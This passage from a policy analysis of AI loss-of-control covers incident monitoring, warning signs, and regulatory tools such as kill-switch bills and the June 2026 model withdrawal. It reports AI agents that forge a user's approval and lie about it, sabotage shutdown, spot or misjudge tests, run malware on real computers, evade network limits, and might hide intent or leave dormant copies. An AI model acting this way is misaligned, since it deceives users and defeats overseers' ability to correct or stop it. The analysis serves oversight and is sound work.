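Collecting published conversations is the best-developed of these methods. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, does this through its Loss of Control Observatory, with funding from AISI. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) explains the method and reports the results for October 12, 2025 to March 12, 2026. *Signals in the Noise* rates the method highly, but Shaffer Shane advised on that work, so it is not an independent endorsement.

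The Observatory searches X, formerly Twitter, for posts that mention AI together with suspicious behaviour or a shocked reaction, and that include an image or a link to a conversation. One AI model discards clearly irrelevant posts. A stronger one, Claude Opus 4.6, scores the rest from 0 to 9, and posts that score 5 or more count as credible. To score 5, a post must contain clear evidence, and scheming or related behaviour must be a more plausible explanation than an ordinary error. The researchers then merge reports of the same event.

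| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Posts collected | 3,391,950 |
| Posts that passed the first screening | 183,420 |
| Credible reports | 895 |
| Separate incidents | 698 |

Two people rated 52 posts to check the scoring, and Claude agreed with their consensus slightly better than they agreed with each other. But 516 of the 698 incidents scored exactly 5, so a cut-off of 6 would have removed nearly three quarters of them. The total depends heavily on how Claude scores borderline cases.

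Most of the incidents did little lasting harm, but some matter for enforcement. In one, Claude wrote a message in its user's name approving a website's release, released the site, and then claimed the user had sent the message. If agents can forge approvals, a logged approval is weaker evidence of who was responsible.

### Does a rising count mean rising misbehaviour?

The number of incidents grew 4.9-fold, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last. Posts that passed the first screening grew only 1.7-fold, so more talk about scheming doesn't fully explain the rise. But the count also depends on how much people use agents and how often they notice misbehaviour and post good evidence of it. If people used agents two and a half times as much and became twice as likely to post convincing evidence, the count would rise fivefold even if the agents behaved as before. Shaffer Shane and colleagues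 acknowledge that they cannot separate these causes because they do not know how many interactions went well.

Underreporting would distort the trend only if the reporting rate changed. If users always reported one incident in a hundred, the count would be far too low, but it would still double whenever incidents doubled. The rate may have risen during the five months, because several popular agents came out, including the open-source OpenClaw, and their early users may have been especially keen to share what they saw.

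The later figures need the same caution. IT之家's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026) gives the Observatory's counts as 158 incidents in June, 306 in July, and 1,664 in 2026 up to its report of August 28. July's count was almost double June's, but slightly below the 319 recorded in the month ending March 12. The 2026 total implies an average of more than 200 a month, so June was unusually quiet. The attack on Hugging Face also became public in July, which may have prompted users to look for misbehaviour and post about it.

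The share of incidents that are serious may be more informative than the total number, because extra attention should increase reports of minor cases as well as serious ones. Arab48's *تزايد حوادث فقدان السيطرة على أنظمة الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026) reports that the share in the more serious categories was rising, although most incidents still did no great damage. That rise could still be misleading if news coverage made people more likely to post dramatic cases.

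A falling count would be just as hard to interpret. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) points out that someone must notice an incident, recognise that it matters and report it publicly before the Observatory can record it. The count would therefore fall whether agents became more obedient or better at hiding their actions.

### The signs of gradual erosion

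Gradual erosion leaves traces in the authority's own records, so an authority does not have to rely on strangers' posts. At least four signs are measurable:

- The share of violations that end in a sanction. The authority knows how many sanctions it imposed, but has to estimate the number of violations, for instance by investigating a random sample of transactions.
- The time from a violation to the moment someone notices it. In 2026 this was three days for AISI's cyber test and 54 days for OpenAI's breach of the Medicare portal.
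- The share of agent actions that a person reviews.
- The share of agent decisions that people overrule.

The average time to notice a violation can look shorter than it is. If an authority averages the detection times only for violations that occurred in the past 90 days, no case can have taken longer than 90 days, and undiscovered violations are left out. A better method is to take all known violations that occurred in a given month, such as January, and track how many were discovered within 30, 90 and 180 days.

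A falling override rate is ambiguous too. If an inspectorate's agent makes mistakes in 10% of its files and inspectors catch 80% of them, they overrule it in 8% of cases. If they overrule it in only 2% a year later, the agent may now make mistakes in just 2.5% of files, or it may make as many as before while inspectors catch only 20% of them. The inspectorate can find out which by planting 50 errors in the files. Inspectors who are still alert would catch about 40 of them, and tired ones about 10.

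None of these signs has an obvious danger level. In Kleiman's model, the share of violations that must lead to a penalty depends on what compliance costs. With a penalty of $15, that share is 67% if compliance costs $10, but only 20% if it costs $3. A sanction rate of 50% would therefore be too low in the first case but more than enough in the second. Authorities rarely know what compliance costs each company, and companies have a reason to exaggerate it.

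Small declines also multiply along the chain of enforcement. If the success rate of each of the four links slips from 80% to 70%, the share of violations that end in a sanction falls from 41% to 24%, a loss of about two fifths. An official responsible for one link would see only a drop of ten percentage points, which a budget cut or a difficult year could explain.

### Slower recovery from small shocks

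Ecologists have looked for a sign that does indicate how near a tipping point is. Marten Scheffer and colleagues reviewed the evidence in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (2009), which covers systems including lakes, the climate, financial markets and the brain. Many such systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach an abrupt change, an effect known as "critical slowing down". Similarly, a ball pushed away from the bottom of a bowl takes longer to roll back when the bowl is shallower.

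The regulator whose spare capacity shrank every year could have seen the problem in its recovery times. With spare capacity for 100 extra cases a year, it clears a surge of 35 in about four months. In the seventh year, with spare capacity for 40, it needs ten and a half months. By then it has still coped with every surge, but its recovery time has more than doubled. In the eighth year it would need 14 months, so the next surge would arrive before it had finished.

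The usual mathematical version tracks how far a quantity, such as the weekly number of violations, is from its normal level:

xₜ₊₁ = a·xₜ + eₜ

Here xₜ is the difference from normal in week t, eₜ is a new random disturbance, and a is the share of the difference that remains a week later. As the system approaches its tipping point, a rises towards 1. Ordinary fluctuations also grow, because each disturbance has barely faded when the next arrives. The variance of xₜ is 1/(1 − a²) times the variance of eₜ.

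| Value of a | Weeks until a surge shrinks to a tenth | Variance relative to the disturbances |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 1.3 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 2.8 |
| 0.9 | 22 | 5.3 |
| 0.95 | 45 | 10.3 |

Measuring *a* takes a lot of data. If its true value is 0.5, an estimate from 12 weekly counts has a margin of error of about 0.5, which is too wide to be useful. With 100 weekly counts the margin is about 0.17, narrow enough to tell 0.5 from 0.8. An authority would therefore need about two years of weekly counts for a reliable starting value and a similar period to detect a change, and it would have to count violations the same way throughout. The Observatory's record is too short for this, and its numbers change with public attention. New AI models may also change agents' behaviour every few months, long before the authority has enough data on the old ones.

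Critical slowing down would be most useful as a warning sign where slow erosion ends in a sudden break. It would not warn of a shock large enough to overwhelm a healthy authority. It can also be absent before a cascade. In Kuran's example, one person protests in each of the first three years and nine protest in the fourth, so there are no fluctuations to measure beforehand.

### Why might a sudden break give little notice?

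Agents that wait for a good opportunity may give no sign of their intentions beforehand, and the better they are at planning, the fewer mistakes they should make. Developers try to get around this by testing agents in situations where misbehaviour would benefit them. In a Palisade Research experiment that Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs so it could finish its task. Such results are valuable, but they come from models that do not hide what they are doing.

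Models may also recognise that they are being tested. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which Apollo Research and OpenAI trained o3 to reason about written rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly in a test. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% across 26 kinds of test that differed from the training. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they were being evaluated, and the researchers found causal evidence that this awareness reduces covert actions. They could not rule out that it caused part of the improvement.

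If training had only made the model better at spotting tests, it would still act covertly in 13% of the tests it failed to recognise. To bring the overall rate down to 0.4%, it would have to recognise about 97% of all tests and behave well in every one of those. That seems unlikely, so the training probably improved the model's behaviour as well. But a model can recognise a test without writing that down, so its written reasoning gives only a minimum for how often it recognises one.

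A model can also behave worse when it believes it is being tested. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, during one of Anthropic's cyber tests Claude noted that an action would be a real attack on the real internet, but concluded that the environment was staged and went ahead. Its malicious software ran on 15 real computers. Test results could therefore understate or overstate how badly a model would behave in ordinary use, depending on what it thinks a test permits.

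Tests can also miss misbehavior that targets only a few users. Research that Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite found that models could learn to manipulate vulnerable users even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, while behaving properly with everyone else. At that rate, a test with 50 randomly chosen users would include no vulnerable ones 36% of the time (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36). Testers would need about 150 users for a 95% chance of including at least one.

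Signs that agents have the opportunity to defect are easier to find than signs that they intend to. The three summer incidents that the Institute for Security and Technology analysed shared conditions that an auditor could have found in advance: some safety filters were off, nobody was monitoring the agents in real time, and the agents had a route to the internet. Unclear or impossible tasks also played a part, but Scientific American notes that some of AISI's agents exceeded their instructions even when they could have finished the task as intended. A regulator can also measure how many agents in a market run on one model, which is an upper limit on how many could defect together by reasoning alike. These signs show how much damage agents could do, but not whether they will defect.

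### How reassuring is a quiet year?

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability in the light of evidence, shows how little an absence of incidents may prove. Suppose an authority thinks there is a 10% chance that a widely used model conceals harmful intent. A year without a serious incident is 90% likely if it does, because the model is usually careful. It is 95% likely if it does not, since even a harmless model can cause an accident. After a quiet year, the probability of concealed intent is

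(0.10 × 0.90) ÷ (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 0.095

The authority's estimate of the probability of concealed intent has fallen from 10% to 9.5%. Ten quiet years would reduce it only to about 6%, if the years were independent and the model did not change. A serious incident would be stronger evidence, raising an estimate of 10% to about 18%, because it is twice as likely with concealed intent (10%) as without it (5%).

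A model that took special care to avoid suspicion might even have fewer accidents than a harmless one. If a model with concealed intent had a 97% chance of a quiet year, such a year would slightly raise the estimated probability of concealed intent, to 10.2%.

Better tests make good behaviour more reassuring. If a test would expose concealed intent half the time and rarely flagged a harmless model, passing it would lower the estimated chance of concealed intent from 10% to about 5.5%. This assumes the model does not recognise the test. With gradual erosion, a year without reported violations is easier to interpret, because officials can check whether they were still looking for them.

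### Do warning shots help?

A warning shot can alert people to a danger that measurements missed. Shaffer Shane and colleagues compare minor AI incidents to near misses in aviation, which reveal weaknesses before they cause a crash. They add that public reports of an incident forced the software company Replit to update its agent. The attack on Hugging Face likewise led OpenAI to discover the Medicare breach.

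But people can also miss or misread a warning. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, OpenAI disclosed in July that earlier models had hit the same obstacle in its test environment and given up. Those attempts showed that agents were probing the barrier, but anyone who looked only at the results would have concluded that it held.

Repairing every small failure could also remove the medium-sized warnings, as Christiano feared, and without them society may not agree on an expensive response. Whether this is dangerous depends on where large failures come from. Suppose they grow from small ones, and a sector would have 1,000 small failures in a decade. If one in ten becomes medium-sized, and one in ten of those becomes large, there would be 100 medium-sized failures and 10 large ones without repairs. If people stop 99% of the small failures before they grow, they can expect one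 medium-sized failure and 0.1 large ones, so the danger falls by the same proportion as the number of warnings.

If there is also one large failure per decade that does not start small, for example because agents wait until they can succeed, repairs still reduce medium-sized failures from 100 to one, but the expected number of large failures is 1.1. Officials would see a hundredfold drop in the failures they learn from, while most of the remaining danger would come from failures that give no warning.

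This is a reason to record failures as well as repair them. Near-miss reports preserve the information without the damage, and Arab48 reports that Shaffer Shane has asked AI companies to disclose even minor incidents and near misses. Such reports may not persuade legislatures, however, which tend to act after visible harm.

The companies' response to the summer's incidents could have the effect Christiano describes. *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) argues that AI companies moved quickly to lock down their systems, but the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with AI capabilities. If so, visible escapes may become rarer without anyone getting better at noticing hidden ones.

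### Signs by path

The lead times below are rough judgments based on the cases and models described so far, and they assume that somebody examines the data as it arrives. That assumption matters because incident databases can take weeks or months to add a case, as Shaffer Shane and colleagues point out, and even the EU's AI Act gives companies 2 to 15 days to report a serious incident.

| Sign | Path | Likely lead time | Source of data |
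|---|---|---|---|
| Falling share of violations sanctioned | Gradual erosion | Years | Case files and random audits |
| Longer time from violation to notice | Gradual erosion | Months to years | Incident reports that give both dates |
| Fewer agent actions reviewed by people | Gradual erosion | Months to years | Logs of the organisation using the agent |
| Reviewers catching fewer planted errors | Gradual erosion | Months to years | Tests within that organisation |
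| Slower recovery from surges in violations | Erosion that ends in a break | Months to years, after about two years of data | Consistent weekly counts |
| More frequent or more serious public reports | Either | Days to months | Posts on X and other platforms |
| Jump in a model's ability to evade controls | Sudden break | Weeks to months | Tests by developers, AISI and METR |
| Many agents in one market relying on one model | Sudden break | Months, but no indication of timing | Purchasing records and company disclosures |
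| Failed or abandoned attempts to get past controls | Sudden break | Days to weeks | Developers' internal logs |
| Covert actions in tests | Sudden break | Unknown, and possibly none if models recognise the tests | Developers and outside testers |

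## Where can regulators intervene on each path, and for how long?

A warning sign helps only if someone still has the power and time to act on it. Authorities and companies can intervene at five stages, from before a developer trains a model to after an agent has caused harm. Early measures matter most against a sudden break, which may leave no time for later ones. Gradual erosion leaves more time, so authorities can apply what they learn from one violation to the next.

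| Stage | Who can act | Main measures | Time needed | Path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Legislatures, developers | Limits on computing, capability thresholds | Immediate once in force | Mainly sudden |
| Before release | Developers, testing institutes, the EU's AI Office | Outside tests, staged release | Weeks | Mainly sudden |
| During deployment | Principals, cloud providers, auditors | Limits on permissions, monitoring, audits | Minutes to months | Both |
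| During an incident | Principals, cloud providers, governments with emergency powers | Isolation, shutdown | Minutes to days | Mainly sudden |
| After an incident | Regulators, courts | Reports, corrective orders, fines | Days to years | Mainly gradual |

These times assume that the authority already has the power it needs. If it needs a new statute first, that may take two years.

### Before training

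Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced companion bills that would restrict the largest training runs. According to Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, the restrictions would cover systems trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and last until a federal review process is working. Violators could spend up to 20 years in prison. Both bills are still in committee.

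An authority can apply such a limit without knowing what the finished model will do, because a developer has to plan its computing in advance. But the limit goes out of date as software improves. Suppose better methods halve the computing needed for a given capability every four and a half months. After 15 months, a developer could use 10²⁵ operations to build a model that once took 10²⁶. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill on the most advanced models, which sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. If Congress never updated that threshold, the law would not cover the new model.

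A capability threshold ties duties to what a model can do. For example, a developer might have to strengthen its security before it continues to train a model that can take over a corporate network. The developer can't measure that ability in advance, so it has to test the model repeatedly during training. If the length of the tasks a model can complete doubles every four months, it grows by about 19% between monthly tests but eightfold between yearly ones. Monthly tests therefore let the developer set the threshold much closer to the dangerous level.

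### Before release

The European Union has the strongest powers at this stage. According to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026), the European Commission can evaluate models before release, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Providers of very capable models must also let outside experts test those models, as the Commission's executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen explained in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

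The United States relies on developers' cooperation. An executive order of June 2 told agencies to develop a voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models up to 30 days before release, and ruled out mandatory licensing. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the agency that tests models, has agreements with five developers and has completed more than 40 evaluations. But Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, puts the center's staff at about 30 and its spending at about a tenth of its British counterpart's. He proposes a permanent agency that would conduct a 30-day review before each release. He argues that this would add little delay because the review could run alongside developers' existing safety tests.

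Staged release, in which a developer gives a model to a few customers before everyone else, can reveal faults that tests miss. Suppose a model takes a harmful action in one task out of 10,000. If the first customers run 30,000 tasks, they have a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful action, and on average they would see three. If the developer instead released the model to everyone at once, and customers ran ten million tasks before anyone noticed the fault, the model would take about 1,000 harmful actions.

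Widening access in stages works against accidental faults, but it could backfire with an agent that is waiting for a good opportunity. Each stage gives the agent more access and a better chance of success, so it has a reason to wait. Its good behaviour in the first stage is then weak evidence of how it will behave in the last. The developer can reduce this problem by improving its controls at each stage, so that wider access does not improve the agent's chance of defecting successfully.

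Regulators have much less time to intervene on openly released models. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone with enough computing power can run a copy, and no later order will recover all the copies. An authority can therefore act on every copy only until release.

### During deployment

An agent can do only what its access allows. Stix and colleagues recommend that organisations examine where they will use an agent, what resources it will have and what it may do with them. They focus on these external limits because researchers do not yet understand well enough how a model's abilities and tendencies lead to loss of control.

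If the bakery chain decides that its purchasing agent needs an email account to arrange deliveries, it should list everything else the agent could do with the account, including writing to competitors, and then allow the agent to email only mills and hauliers. Security engineers call this the principle of least privilege. This restriction would have stopped the exchange of bids by email whether the agent meant to collude or had misunderstood its task.

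Stix and colleagues expect competition to push organisations to give AI systems more access for more important work. They argue that society will probably reach a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have enough capability and access to cause a loss of control if something triggers it. The trigger could be a system pursuing the wrong goals or an ordinary malfunction, so the danger would remain even if the systems were perfectly aligned. The argument is theoretical and doesn't estimate how likely particular scenarios are. If it is right, limits and monitoring will have to last as long as people use such systems.

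Permissions also tend to accumulate, because people quickly notice a missing one but rarely notice one they no longer need. An organisation can counter this by making each permission expire after 90 days unless somebody renews it. If agents have hundreds of small permissions, however, tired staff may renew them all without reading them, much as most of Anthropic's testers approved dangerous commands. The organisation would do better to let minor permissions lapse automatically and ask staff about only a few important ones.

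Regulators can also intervene through cloud providers, because a few companies own most of the data centres that run frontier models. These companies can see unusual demand for computing and suspend an account within minutes, but they usually do not know what the customer's agents are trying to do. They may also have conflicts of interest. Amazon, for example, supplies Anthropic with computing power, has invested in it and competes with it. In June, Amazon researchers reportedly found a way round the safeguards on Anthropic's models, and Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury Secretary. A rule that asks cloud providers to report dangers should therefore also require someone independent to check the reports.

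### A shutdown in one evening

The US government acted on Amazon's report within about a day. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to stop all foreign nationals from using two of its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). It could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models worldwide within hours (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). Fable 5 was publicly available again after 18 days.

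Officials had first asked for a voluntary pause but did not get one, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. The government then most likely relied on export-control law, which lets it impose a licence requirement by letter without the usual public consultation. Rozenshtein finds this legally plausible but doubts that using a model on an American server counts as an export. An Anthropic customer has challenged the order in court.

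The two sides also disputed the facts. The government's side said people could use the flaw to make a cyberweapon work. Anthropic replied that the flaw was narrow, and that the government already knew about the few minor vulnerabilities it exposed, which people could also find with other public models. The letter did not explain the security concern in detail.

This shows how quickly a government can shut down a model that one willing company runs on servers it controls. It is much weaker evidence of how quickly a government could stop an agent that resists or has spread to other computers. The government issued the order because of the danger that people would misuse the models, so it did not test whether officials could recognise an agent breaking the rules.

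### The AI Kill Switch Act

Congress is considering the AI Kill Switch Act, introduced on July 23, which would require companies to maintain the ability to slow or stop their most powerful systems. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to use it after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026)).

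According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the power would apply after certain incidents, such as a system sabotaging an instruction to shut down, hiding its actions from monitors, or causing ten deaths or $100 million in damage. An order would have to fit the danger, so officials might begin by disabling a single capability or reducing the system's computing power. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and later go to court, but it would have to obey in the meantime. Defying an emergency order could cost $20 million a day.

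That penalty would be severe for the smallest companies the bill covers and modest for the largest. The bill applies only to systems that earn at least $500 million a year, or about $1.4 million a day, so the fine would be almost 15 times the smallest covered system's daily revenue. For a system that earns $20 billion a year, the fine would be a little over a third of daily revenue.

The bill probably would not have covered the Hugging Face attack that prompted it, which began in a test with an unreleased model. It excludes incidents in structured tests and systems that companies do not offer to customers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Congress could fix this by covering any test in which an agent reaches an outside system. The bill's revenue threshold also leaves out small operators of open-source agents, who have less reputation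 to lose.

In late November the bill was still in the Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before January 3, when the next Congress begins. Democrats will then control both chambers, but according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the scope and timing of any law are uncertain because a Republican will still be president.

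### Circuit breakers and escalation

An authority that can shut agents down still has to decide when to do so and how far to go. Gruetzemacher recommends different responses to accidental and adversarial losses of control. In an accident, such as trading agents driving one another into ever faster sales, an automatic circuit breaker can end the danger by cutting the connection between the agents, and people can reset it after an investigation. An adversarial system adapts to each countermeasure, so people have to escalate step by step and keep each measure in place until they have verified that it worked.

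His three severity classes depend on how much infrastructure the response must disrupt:

| Class | Accidental loss | Adversarial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0: no major disruption to infrastructure | Automatic switch-off, isolation, human checkpoints | Closer monitoring, isolation, defensive AI |
| 1: significant restrictions | Emergency shutdowns ordered by regulators, limits on national networks and computing | Cutting networks and access to computing, international response |
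| 2: widespread emergency shutdown | Coordinated shutdowns across several countries | Shutting down power and production, despite catastrophic side effects |

Automatic breakers suit the lower classes better because of false alarms. Suppose a company has one real incident a year, and its monitor catches it but also raises a false alarm on 1% of other days. The breaker will trip wrongly three or four times a year, so nearly four in five trips will be mistakes. That is tolerable if each mistake stops one company's agents for an hour, but it would be disastrous if each one cut off a country's electricity.

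The July attack fit neither column neatly, because the agents evaded restrictions and worked together, as adversaries would, but were trying to pass a test. OpenAI took nine days just to connect its agents with the attack, so a plan that began with a diagnosis would have started too late. An easy, reversible measure such as cutting the agents' internet access makes sense in both cases, and investigators can determine the agents' goals afterwards.

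Gruetzemacher also warns that stopping a system does not remove the threat, because an adversarial agent might leave dormant copies on other machines that could restart once people relaxed the restrictions. He recommends removing the threat before bringing systems back in a "safe mode" while engineers check them. If the breaker fails or an attacker compromises it, the system should disconnect by default.

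All of this requires people to know their roles beforehand. Gruetzemacher says a 2025 RAND report on emergency preparedness, by Somani and colleagues, emphasises organisational readiness and coordination between the parties involved. OpenAI's email to a public mailbox about the Medicare breach shows why even simple, inexpensive preparation matters, such as keeping a list of emergency contacts.

### Who could make the companies pause?

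OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their own work in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describe the earlier pauses, and the Press Trust of India and the Associated Press reported on the last one.

| What stopped | What came before | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's training of its latest models for deployment | The attack on Hugging Face | Two weeks |
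| OpenAI's largest planned training run | The attack on Hugging Face | Until August 28 |
| Anthropic's outside cyber tests and riskier training environments | Breaches of three organisations during tests | Several weeks |
| Most other training, tests and tool use with OpenAI's most capable models | An agent getting past a network restriction on September 20 | Until OpenAI was confident in new safeguards |

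The sources disagree about the last trigger. The Press Trust of India cites the incident of September 20, while the Associated Press links the pause to agents that probed US government websites during the summer.

No authority publicly ordered any of these pauses, and the companies decided for themselves when it was safe to resume. The Commerce Department had shown in June that it could block access to a model, but its order did not cover training. From August, the AI Office could have restricted a model's sale in Europe, but it probably could not have stopped a training run in the United States. It sent its first formal requests only after OpenAI had announced its two-week pause.

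The pauses show that developers can stop valuable work when they see a serious danger, but the pauses may have been too short to fix the problem. The September 20 incident happened 23 days after OpenAI restarted its largest run. An outside authority with the power to approve the restart could have asked for proof that the new controls worked, but it would have needed staff who could judge that proof.

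### After an incident

Regulators can prevent repeated violations only if they learn about the first ones. On November 6, almost four months after the attack on Hugging Face, the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had had, which models were involved and which incidents had occurred in Europe. Virkkunen told ECO that the companies had reported incidents as the law requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

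A duty to report within a fixed time cannot solve that last problem, because the time limit usually runs from when the company becomes aware of the incident. Under the AI Kill Switch Act's 15-day limit, a company that took 54 days to discover a breach could lawfully report it 69 days after it happened. Regulators therefore also need rules on monitoring and record-keeping, and sources of information other than the company. The EU has opened a confidential channel for employees who want to report illegal conduct, and AP says the Commission reserves the right to interview company staff during investigations.

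Penalties could take much longer. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes a draft EU procedure that would give the Commission five years to impose a fine. Each of six investigative steps would restart the period, up to a maximum of ten years. This would prevent companies from escaping fines by delaying an investigation, but a fine after ten years would do little to change how they supervise today's agents. The power to issue corrective orders matters more while agents are still changing every few months.

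California's Senate Bill 53 requires developers to identify, respond to and report critical safety incidents, including loss of control. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Mondaq. The FRONTIER Act could override such state laws, because the version introduced in the House would bar states from imposing their own audit and incident-reporting duties. Its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, is reworking it to preserve stricter state laws and to require audits of AI systems that help build their successors (Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

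### Whom should an authority punish first?

An authority can sometimes restore compliance without more staff. In the example from The Volokh Conspiracy, Al and Bob both violate the rule because the authority can impose its $15 penalty on only one of them, and each hopes it will be the other. Kleiman proposes that the authority announce that it will punish Al if both violate. Al would then be certain to pay the penalty if he violated, so he complies, which costs him $10. Bob knows that Al will comply and that he would be the only violator, so he complies too, and the authority punishes nobody.

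The same reasoning extends to 1,000 firms. The authority ranks them and promises to punish the highest-ranked violators first. The first firm complies, so the second becomes the most likely target and complies too, and so on down the list. Once every firm was violating, an authority that chose violators at random would need a capacity of more than 667 to make them all comply.

Real firms may not trust such a long chain of reasoning. Kleiman therefore recommends "dynamic concentration", in which the authority focuses on a small group until its members comply and then uses the freed capacity to add more firms. With a capacity of 100, it could get 1,000 firms to comply in ten rounds. He cites a probation programme and a crackdown on drug dealing as evidence that this can work. Both involved people whom officials could identify and watch, which is not yet true of many AI agents.

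The order in which an authority takes cases matters if some firms will never comply. In the earlier example based on Bowles's estimate, 50 of 1,000 firms always violated the rules, 200 always complied, and 750 complied only if the threat of enforcement was convincing. An authority that could handle 30 cases lost control when it chose them at random.

| Whom the authority punishes first | Violations | Penalties |
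|---|---|---|
| The 50 that always violate | 800 | 30 |
| The 750 that respond to threats | 50 | 30 |

If the authority starts with the 50 persistent violators, it uses up its capacity on 30 of them, and the other firms know they are safe from enforcement. If it puts the 750 firms first, they all comply, and it can spend its whole capacity on the persistent violators. This order could look unfair, because the firms most willing to obey come first. It would also be wrong if one persistent violator could cause a catastrophe.

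In Europe, SaferAI's Chloé Touzet told Soares that regulators should not neglect biological risks or loss of control merely because no visible warning shot has occurred. She advises the AI Office to concentrate on the few developers of the most capable models, where a violation could do the most harm. Even a small team could credibly threaten each of these developers because there are few of them. For the many smaller operators, an authority would have to trace agents to their principals before it could rank anyone. It would still have to detect at least two thirds of violations to deter even the top-ranked firm.

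### Is early enforcement better?

Kulick and colleagues' finding that early enforcement achieves more applies when another change has increased the rewards for breaking the law, such as a rise in tobacco taxes that makes smuggling more profitable. Cheaper and more capable agents could have a similar effect by reducing the money and effort needed to break the law. The comparison is limited because people buy smuggled cigarettes to save on tax, whereas an agent may break the law without anyone intending it. The study was part of work done under contract to the tobacco company Altria, though Kulick and colleagues state that the funders had no editorial control.

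The earlier capacity model shows how delay could make compliance harder to restore. Suppose 200 firms violate a rule today and another 100 join them every month. An authority that picks cases at random needs a capacity of about 134 to restore compliance now, and each month of delay adds about 67. If it instead concentrates on one group of 100 at a time, for three months each, it needs six months to deal with 200 violators and two and a half years to deal with 1,000, even if no more join.

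Delays also leave some agents outside the law. The EU, for example, has postponed its rules on high-risk AI in areas such as recruitment, credit and law enforcement. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), systems already in use when the rules take effect will generally be covered only if their design later changes significantly, although systems for public authorities have separate provisions. Companies therefore have an incentive to install agents before then.

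An authority that acts too early may not know which conduct is harmful, so it could punish useful experiments or enforce a safeguard that does nothing. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch' Act Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, warns that companies may treat a legal minimum as sufficient and stop competing on safety. This is a good argument against early detailed technical rules, but a weaker one against early enforcement of duties to report incidents and keep records, because those duties help an authority discover what the detailed rules should be.

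### Proof that people can still do the work

Audits can also show whether an organisation has become too dependent on its agents. A regulator could require the safety inspectorate to have inspectors attempt 20 cases a year without the agent, all of which experienced staff once solved by hand. At 80 hours each, the cases would take 1,600 hours, or 2% of the 50 inspectors' time. If inspectors solved 18 cases in the first year but only 11 three years later, the inspectorate would have strong grounds to resume training.

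A practice shutdown tests the organisation as well as its staff. The inspectorate could switch the agent off for a day without warning most employees, and see whether they can find the case files, contact witnesses and stop an unsafe factory from opening. A day is too short to test a full investigation, but long enough to reveal basic problems, such as staff being unable to log in to the old filing system.

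Independent auditors should choose the cases and the date of each audit, because an inspectorate that depends on its AI agent has a reason to choose easy cases. Rasser suggests several safeguards against auditors growing too close to the organisations they examine, including competition between accredited evaluators, public funding and a waiting period before officials can work for the industry. These safeguards would make audits more expensive, but regulators learn little from an audit that always passes.

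### When remedies conflict

An attacker who forged a shutdown order to a central off-switch might disable agents that hospitals or banks rely on. Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) makes an extreme version of this objection. The AI Kill Switch Act would avoid part of the danger because each company would operate its own switch and the government would have no direct access to its servers. But if thousands of organisations depend on one model, the switch of the company that runs it is still a single point of failure. Gruetzemacher's rule that a compromised breaker should disconnect the system also means an attacker can cause an outage by compromising the breaker.

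The June shutdown showed this harm. CEPA argues that it hurt the people who were using the models to defend computer systems, and the customer that sued said that losing access threatened its survival. Backups reduce the harm, and the bill would let officials require companies to move dependent services to an earlier model or another system.

Gradual dependence on agents also makes it harder to prevent a sudden break. Suppose an uncontrolled agent would cause $10 billion in damage and a shutdown would cost $200 million. An authority that wants to minimise expected losses should shut the agent down if the chance of that damage is above 2%. If organisations come to rely on the agent so heavily that a shutdown costs $2 billion, the threshold rises to 20%, and by the time the risk is that high it may be too late to act. Spending on backups and staff skills keeps shutdown costs low enough for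 the authority to act early.

Requiring strong evidence can also conflict with acting quickly. Rasser wants the government to justify its orders with independently checked evidence, and proposes a 72-hour review of urgent threats followed by a temporary order. This would have prevented some of the confusion in June, but the attack on Hugging Face lasted only about two days, less than the time allowed for the review. An authority could instead order a 24-hour freeze on limited evidence and require stronger evidence to extend it. Ten mistaken one-day freezes would cause less downtime than the 18 days in June.

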